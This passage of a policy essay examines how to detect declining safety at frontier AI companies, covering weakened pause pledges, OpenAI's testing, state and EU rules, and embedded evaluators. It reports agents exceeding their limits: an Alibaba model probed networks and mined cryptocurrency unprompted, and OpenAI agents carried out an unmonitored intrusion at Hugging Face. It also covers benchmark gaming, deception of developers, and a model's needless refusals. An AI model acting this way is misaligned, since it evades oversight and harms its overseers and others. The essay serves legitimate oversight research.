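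After these allowances, the index is weak evidence that outcomes got worse at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta. It is stronger evidence of worse outcomes at xAI, where the low grade matches a documented, large-scale harm.

### Weakened pledges to pause

The Future of Life Institute reports in the July 2026 edition that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold. This is the edition's most important process finding. Anthropic replaced its pledge with a commitment to consider a pause, depending on what its competitors do. OpenAI's framework also allows it to adjust its requirements in response to competitors. Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework.

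The grades for safety frameworks mostly don't reflect this retreat. Between December 2025 and July 2026, Anthropic's rose from C+ to B− and Meta's from D+ to C−, while OpenAI's stayed the same and only Google DeepMind's fell. Reviewers graded how well companies identify, analyse, treat and govern risk, and a more detailed framework can score better on all four even if it commits the company to less. One reviewer nevertheless thought that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

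These pledges are also unusually direct evidence about cause. When a company's rules let it lower its standards if rivals' standards are lower, competition is part of its stated reason for doing so. Reviewers warned that such conditions encourage a race to the bottom.

A company can weaken its pledge without doing less safety work. The original promises may never have been credible, in which case the new wording is only more honest. Conditional promises can also support restraint, much as firms' responses to each other do in Fudenberg and Koh's model. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of a slowdown or pause, provided other leading companies join. But they didn't say what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide, and neither offered to go first. Without those terms, a rival has little reason to expect its own restraint to make a difference.

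The reviewers aren't neutral. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk and several panel members are known for similar concerns. Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their models' weights. These objections count more against the letter grades than against the finding on pledges, which anyone can check by comparing the old and new versions of a framework.

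### Six explanations and how to check them

At least six explanations could account for a disagreement between process and outcome. Each predicts something that an observer could look for.

| Explanation | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|
| More productive effort | Testers cover more in fewer days, and the better score holds up against attacks that the developer hasn't seen |
| Delayed harm | Investigators trace a later failure to a test or safeguard that the developer had dropped |
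| Defence concentrated where tests look | The same model does no better, or does worse, on hazards that no prominent test covers |
| Gaming | The improvement disappears when testers rewrite the prompts |
| Rising capability or use | Total harm rises, but the rate per attempt or per hour of use doesn't, or the old model causes less damage behind the same safeguards |
| A changed measure | The disagreement disappears when someone scores the old model in the new way |

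Testers should start by scoring the old model again with the current measure, because a changed measure can produce a disagreement in either direction and this check usually takes the least work. If the disagreement remains, they can try new attacks aimed at the same hazard. A model with better defences should resist these attacks, while one that its developer trained on known prompts should fail. Testers can then try a different hazard to find out whether the better defences are general or cover only what outsiders usually test.

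Z.ai's GLM 5.1 shows why one score isn't enough. It had the best result of the eight models in the July 2026 index on AIR-Bench, which measures the share of inappropriate requests that a model refuses, at 0.94, but Z.ai received an F for risk assessment. GLM 5.1 also had the worst result on XSTest, which penalises needless refusals, scoring 0.46 when the next lowest model scored 0.75. Part of its success on AIR-Bench therefore probably comes from refusing too readily, whether or not Z.ai intended this. Z.ai also publishes the model's weights without protection against tampering, so a user can remove the refusals.

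Alibaba Cloud also had a strong score and a weak process grade. Its Qwen model had the best HELM Safety result of the eight, at 0.98, but the company received an F for risk assessment. Another model that Alibaba was training probed internal networks, opened a connection to an outside address and diverted computing power to mining cryptocurrency, without being instructed to. The company's firewall flagged this activity before its researchers noticed it. HELM Safety doesn't test agents that act on a network, so a high score doesn't show that a model would avoid such behavior.

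Delayed harm is the hardest explanation to check, because someone has to wait for the harm to appear and then show that an earlier cut in safety work caused it. Without evidence of that link, critics could blame any later failure on any earlier cut. Rising capability or use mainly explains the opposite disagreement, in which outcomes worsen although the developer is doing more. If a new model causes more damage than the old one with the same safeguards, the developer has to do more to keep harm at its earlier level.

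Suppose an observer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer is skimping on safety. Suppose also that testing is short in 80% of cases where a developer is skimping and in 40% of cases where it isn't, because automation can also shorten tests. Learning that testing was short then raises the probability of skimping to 67%. If a follow-up check finds a better jailbreak score, which occurs in 50% of skimping cases and 70% of the others, the probability falls only to 59%.

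Testers then try attacks that the developer hasn't seen. If the improvement holds up in 30% of the skimping cases and 80% of the others, a good result lowers the probability to 35% and a bad one raises it to 83%. The new attacks therefore tell the observer much more than the original score did. (The numbers are invented, and the calculation treats the observations as independent. If short testing itself inflates the original score, that score is worth even less.)

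### OpenAI's shorter testing and better scores

More public evidence of both kinds is available for OpenAI than for most developers. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's testing had become much shorter. But the company's models later became much better at resisting prompt injection.

A changed measure explains part of this disagreement. The prompt-injection scores come from the same tests and are comparable, but the figures for testing time are not. The newspaper compared GPT-4 with o3, both older than GPT-5.1. OpenAI has since told the Future of Life Institute that the longest continuous access it gave any outside evaluator before releasing GPT-5.5 was between two and three weeks. This is shorter than the six months for GPT-4 and longer than the few days for o3, but it covers only outside evaluators. Testing may have become longer again after 2025, or outsiders may have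 had more time than OpenAI's own staff.

There is good evidence that effort became more productive. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran an automated search for jailbreaks that would take a single chip about 80 years to repeat, and a count of calendar days would miss nearly all of that work. GPT-6 Astra did better against attackers that OpenAI had kept out of training, so gaming is unlikely to be the main explanation, though the evidence would be stronger if outsiders had run the test.

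OpenAI's defences were still uneven. In the Center for AI Safety's benchmarks, GPT-5.5 was the best model in the index at resisting attacks on agents and at not lying under pressure. But on dangerous virology questions, where a lower score is better, it scored 84.0 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 42.3. OpenAI may block such questions with separate filters that the benchmark did not include. However, the UK institute repeatedly succeeded with cyber jailbreaks against GPT-5.6, which also suggests uneven defences. These results are consistent with OpenAI having improved most against the attacks it tests most.

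The intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026 is only weak evidence of delayed harm, because longer testing of o3 in 2025 would probably not have led OpenAI to switch on the monitors that could have caught the intrusion. The order in which OpenAI tests its models and starts using them internally seems more relevant. OpenAI told the institute that outside safety tests of GPT-5.5 finished only after broad internal use of the model had begun. Meta's outside tests of its own leading model finished before broad internal use. Under OpenAI's order, a dangerous model could be in use inside the company before outside testers have reported what it can do.

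Rising capability may explain why incidents became more serious in the same period, but it can't explain why scores improved while testing time fell, because more capable models would tend to make outcomes worse.

The most plausible explanation is that OpenAI's defences against prompt injection improved through work that calendar days don't measure, while its supervision of agents in internal tests didn't keep up. Someone who relied only on outcomes would have been right about prompt injection but had no warning of the intrusion, while someone who relied only on testing time would have expected weaker defences and worried about the wrong stage of the work. The case therefore favours requiring both kinds of evidence.

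However, more indicators of each kind wouldn't necessarily have helped. The important process fact was whether OpenAI's monitors were running during a dangerous test. The AI Safety Index's indicator for internal monitoring measures whether a company has put such controls in place. OpenAI had, but it ran the test without them.

Process evidence is more useful in this period for the narrower question of whether there is a race to the bottom. Better prompt-injection scores are compatible with a race, and the intrusion could have happened at a careless company with no rivals. The weakened pledges are the only evidence in these cases that directly links a lower standard to what competitors do.

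## What oversight can do when the measures disagree

A regulator worried about declining safety can tell developers how to manage their work or what results to reach. The choice also affects which records outsiders will have later. They will have evidence about process if developers must plan and document tests, and about outcomes if developers must report incidents.

### Prescribing plans or prescribing results

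*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts rules by the stage of a firm's work at which they apply. Technology-based rules specify the equipment a firm must use or the steps it must follow. Performance-based rules set a result, such as a limit on workers' exposure to a chemical, and let the firm decide how to achieve it. Management-based rules apply at the planning stage and require the firm to study its own hazards and write a plan to control them. Some also require the firm to follow the plan. In 1996, for example, the US government required meat plants to identify the points in production where they could control contamination, set their own limit for each point and keep records.

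A performance rule works well if the government can cheaply measure the harm a firm causes, or something closely correlated with it. One technical solution may suit all firms if they are alike and their technology is stable. The case for management-based rules is strongest when neither condition holds, because firms know far more about their own hazards than the government does.

The leading frontier AI companies build broadly similar systems, but they replace their models so often that a rule requiring specific safeguards would soon be out of date. For much the same reason, *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) favours management-based rules for AI in general, which require companies to plan for and manage their own risks. Whether a regulator can set required results instead depends on the hazard. It could set a maximum success rate for prompt injection, which testers can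 measure in an afternoon. Catastrophic misuse is too rare to measure, and nobody knows how closely jailbreak scores correlate with it. It therefore seems sensible to set limits on frequent failures and require risk management for rare, severe ones.

Coglianese and Lazer also ask whether regulators should require firms to plan, to carry out their plans, or both. Without a rule, a firm plans only if it expects the benefit to exceed the cost of planning, and it carries out the plan only if that turns out to be profitable. A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals requires firms only to plan. In one survey, about 80% of facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified, presumably because many of the projects saved money.

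AI testing is less likely to pay for itself. A developer that finds a dangerous capability may lose two months to its rivals while it adds safeguards, so requiring developers to test would achieve little unless they also had to act on the results. Requiring them only to fix what they find could be worse than no rule, because it would give them a reason not to look. Coglianese and Lazer think regulators usually need to require both.

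Someone also has to check compliance. The US rule on chemical process safety, adopted in 1992, is management-based and covers the petroleum industry, but the agency that enforces it hardly inspected process safety at Texas City before the explosion. Coglianese and Nash conclude in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* that management-based strategies can help but are too unreliable to be society's main protection.

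### What current rules collect

Four sets of rules now cover the most advanced models. One is the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Meta declined to sign it when it appeared in July 2025. The other three are state laws in California, New York and Illinois. Illinois largely modelled its law on the other two, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), but added a yearly audit by an outside party. Neither of the other states has a similar requirement, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

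| Rule | Process duties | Outcome duties | Who sees the data | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Write a safety framework; report on each model's risks, tests and safeguards | Report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office; the public sees some summaries | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework; summarise risk assessments at each release; report regularly on risks from internal use | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Framework and release summaries are public; the rest goes to state officials | January 2026 |
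| New York RAISE Act | Similar to California's | Report incidents within 72 hours | Framework is public; incident reports go to the state | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Similar to California's, plus a yearly outside audit | Report incidents within 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger | Framework is public; incident reports go to the emergency agency and attorney general | January 2027; framework and audits in January 2028 |

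(The deadlines for Illinois come from the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026), and the two starting dates from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).)

These rules are mainly management-based, but they can usefully produce a dated record of weakened promises. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. If a developer weakens its framework and cites competition as the reason, the public will have direct evidence of the cause.

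The outcome duties are much narrower. The California Legislature defined critical safety incidents as thefts of model weights or losses of control that kill or injure someone, harm from a catastrophic risk, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer. A catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. The intrusion at Hugging Face physically hurt nobody, so it would probably count only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to evade its controls in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. Grok's sexualised images would almost certainly not count.

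California also keeps the incident reports confidential. From 2027 its emergency office will publish a yearly summary that combines the developers' figures and leaves out their names. Readers could learn, for example, that incidents had risen from four to nine, but not whether one company or five had got worse. Public records may already miss many incidents. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the Hugging Face intrusion was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". If even a fraction of the 80 are confirmed, that would be more than outsiders had counted.

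Most of the indicators discussed earlier would still be missing from the public record. California doesn't require developers to publish testing hours, the number of safety staff, the share of computing power used for safety, the expert hours needed for a jailbreak, or the rate of harmful output in live traffic. It also doesn't ask for usage figures, which analysts need to turn incident counts into rates. Developers do have to summarise their test results, but the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted in its analysis of an earlier version of the bill that the version set no particular standards for disclosures. The EU's AI Office may see more in confidential model reports.

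Developers also don't have to file a testing schedule in advance or explain later changes to it. This omission matters especially for detecting a race, because such a record would show whether tests tend to end early after a rival's launch. Keeping it would take little work, since managers presumably have a schedule anyway.

### A series that stays comparable

Developers change their tests along with their models, so someone has to design a series of measurements that stays comparable through these changes. Testers could keep one set of attacks private and run it on every leading model. Each year they would also write a new set and run it on the latest model and the previous one. The invented failure rates below show why they need both sets.

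| | Fixed private set | New set from last year | New set from this year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's model | 20% | 20% | 30% |
| This year's model | 8% | – | 24% |

Last year's model fails on 30% of this year's attacks and the new model on 24%, so the new model fails a fifth less often. A reader who saw only each year's newest test would see failures rise from 20% to 24% and conclude that safety had declined, because this year's attacks are harder. On the fixed set, the improvement is 60%, perhaps because the developer has trained mainly against familiar kinds of attack. Testers can multiply the yearly ratios of failure rates to compare models several years apart, much as statisticians link price indices when the basket of goods changes. Errors also accumulate, so each year's test needs a large sample.

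This method works only if the developer keeps its old model available, with the filters that originally protected it. The test prompts are also hard to keep private, because the company can record any that are sent to its servers and train on them. Testing an isolated copy of the model would prevent this, and a contract forbidding such training would at least discourage it.

For jailbreaks that take skilled people hours to find, testers should give every model the same number of expert hours and the same tools. They should also search each model more than once. If the UK institute searched each system once, its 40-fold ratio has a range of about 2 to 800, and ten independent searches with the same averages would have narrowed that range to about 19 to 85. Testers should record the hours spent on failed searches too, because leaving those searches out would make the strongest models look weaker.

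Analysts should agree on a common denominator for incident rates before seeing the results, and they should report a measure of coverage alongside testing hours. A developer could report 1,000 hours of testing in each of two years but test for ten hazards in the first year and only five of them in the second. A useful report would therefore give the hours for each hazard and list any planned tests that nobody ran. The developer could also plant 20 known weaknesses in a copy of the model and record how many its testers find. If they found 18 in eight weeks of testing and 17 in four, automation would be a credible explanation for the shorter schedule, but not if they found only ten in four weeks.

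No public series meets all these conditions. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists two rounds of outside risk assessment in 2026, in February and March and from August to October. If METR repeats them with the same questions, they could begin such a series.

### Outside audits and embedded evaluators

Illinois's audit will check whether a developer complies with the law, which includes following its own framework. A developer that has weakened its framework will therefore find the audit easier to pass. Auditors could reduce this problem by also checking the developer against the previous year's framework and reporting any step it has stopped taking.

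Outside testers who see only the finished model have a different blind spot. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version couldn't have caught the Hugging Face intrusion, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deception, had an interest in making this argument because it hoped to become an embedded evaluator, but the timing of the intrusion supports it.

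Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with access comparable to an employee's. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged in September 2026 to bring them in, and Sam Altman of OpenAI soon made the same pledge. By late November both companies had signed up evaluators, but only one team had anything close to the promised access.

| Company | Evaluator | What it examines | Terms |
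|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risks, incidents and company practices | Six people with employee-like access; Anthropic can't veto findings |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | The biological and chemical part of a risk report | Narrow scope; needs approval to publish |
| Anthropic | Faculty, part of Accenture | Models, safeguards and alignment | Access and reporting still unsettled when announced |
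| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models work covertly against their developer | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| OpenAI | METR | Misbehaviour in the largest current training run, and monitoring | METR sets its priorities within the agreed scope |
| OpenAI | Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks on site |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | The internal workings of models in training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

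METR's position at Anthropic is the strongest. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, METR's staff can use internal systems about as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, but METR may dispute them publicly. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says METR will publish the results of its assessments.

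OpenAI's terms for evaluators are more restrictive. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) considered the partners credible and the investigations valuable, but found that the programme fell short of Altman's pledge.

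The restriction on messages matters because an evaluator would look in managers' messages for evidence that a rival's launch had cut testing short. Interviews are a partial substitute, but Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. OpenAI's staff may also be reluctant to talk. By October the company had dismissed three employees for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information, and two of them believed the reason was their contact with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this, according to a CNBC report reposted in Formosa Deportiva's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

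Independence is also a concern at Anthropic, which chooses its evaluators and will pay Accenture directly. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, the two companies already have a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter against significant commercial ties between evaluators and developers. If a levy on all large developers funded the evaluations and a public body chose the evaluators, their pay would depend less on what they found.

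A small oversight team can check specific claims, such as whether monitors were running during dangerous tests, as long as it chooses a random sample of the tests itself. If a tenth of the tests had no monitor, a random sample of 30 would include at least one of them about 96% of the time. A security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* objected that six people can't audit a frontier laboratory. Six people can't read everything, but they could check a sample of that size.

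### When to investigate, test more or delay

Regulators and evaluators also need to decide beforehand how they will act on their findings. The table gives a rule for three kinds of disagreement. A severe hazard in the table is one that could kill many people or let agents do serious damage outside the company.

| Disagreement | Investigate by | Require more testing if | Delay the release if |
|---|---|---|---|
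| Less safety work, better test results | Scoring the old model on the new test, then trying new attacks on both | The gain shrinks on new attacks, or the developer dropped a test without replacing it | The dropped test covered a severe hazard, or new attacks expose one |
| More safety work, worse test results | Checking whether the test or the attackers changed | Results are still worse with equal attacker effort | A severe hazard got worse and no other safeguard covers it |
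| Better test results, more harm in use | Dividing by use and checking whether detection improved | The rate per attempt has risen | Investigators trace severe harm to a fault that the next model shares |

OpenAI's release of o3 in April 2025 fits the first row. The reported cut in testing time would have justified only an investigation, since automation might have explained it. But the fine-tuning tests that were reportedly missing concerned biological weapons, so if the Financial Times' sources were right, the rule would have delayed o3 until OpenAI had run them.

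The thresholds depend on how the cost of a false alarm compares with the cost of a missed decline. Let p be the probability that a developer is skimping on safety, L the loss if it releases the model in that case, r the share of the loss that a step prevents, and c the cost of the step. Then

net benefit = p × r × L − c

Suppose the loss L is 100, more testing costs 10 and prevents 30% of the loss, and a delay costs 40 and prevents 80%. More testing is worthwhile once the probability p exceeds 33%, and a delay is better above 60%. If L is ten times greater and the costs stay the same, the thresholds fall to about 3% and 6%. The same evidence can therefore justify delaying a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, but not one that might produce overly graphic descriptions of gore.

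In the earlier example of a developer with short testing and a good jailbreak score, p was 59%. More testing and a delay then have nearly the same net benefit, at 7.6 and 7.1. Trying new attacks first would either lower p to 35%, where more testing is barely worthwhile, or raise it to 83%, where a delay clearly is. Choosing the step after seeing that result raises the expected net benefit to 13.4, so the investigation is worth up to about 5.8. (All these numbers are invented.)

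A regulator that screens every release will start from a lower probability that the developer skimped. If one developer in five skimps, and the new attacks are as informative as before, a single bad result raises that probability only to 47%, because careful developers outnumber careless ones and sometimes fail too. A 47% probability justifies more testing, and a second bad result from an independent set of attacks would raise it to 75% and justify a delay.

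False alarms harm more than the developer's sales. Users go without a better model, rivals outside the regulator's jurisdiction may gain an advantage, and officials who raise several false alarms will find it harder to delay a release that is really dangerous. These harms are a reason to start, in most cases, with a quick, inexpensive investigation. For severe hazards, a missed decline in safety may be impossible to reverse, which is a reason to delay the release while the investigation is under way.

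Few regulators could apply the last column. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model. SB 53 provides for fines of up to $1 million per violation. A company counts as a large developer under that law only if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, or about $1.4 million a day, so the maximum fine for one violation is less than a day's revenue.

### Burden, secrecy and gaming

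Detailed reporting takes time from people who could be testing models. The state laws put most of this burden on a few very large companies, and California accepts a system card in place of a separate release report. A well-managed company should already have many of the proposed records, such as hours spent on each hazard and tests not run. A regulator could also drop duties that produce little information. Exempting smaller developers reduces the burden but carries a risk, because the capable model with the weakest safeguards may come from one of them.

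Secrecy is harder to deal with. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, another Reuters report, published in The Indian Express, says that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared for their trade secrets. Both companies disputed parts of this account. Some details, such as the text of a working jailbreak, would also help attackers. Developers can give the attacks and raw results to a regulator or evaluator, who would publish only failure rates, hours and the range of hazards covered. An evaluator should also be able to say when a redaction affects its conclusions, as Apollo can at OpenAI. Leaving out developers' names protects very little technical information and prevents customers from avoiding a company whose safety has declined.

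Developers also have a reason to game any indicator that carries consequences, as Goodhart's law predicts. California can fine a developer for failing to follow its own framework, which gives developers a reason to promise less. A minimum standard for frameworks would limit how much less they could promise. A company can also report fewer incidents by looking for them less carefully. Regulators should therefore punish concealment more heavily than a promptly reported incident, and evaluators should test whether the company's monitors detect planted misbehaviour. New attacks and unannounced samples make the remaining indicators harder to game, though a developer can still neglect any hazard it knows nobody will examine.
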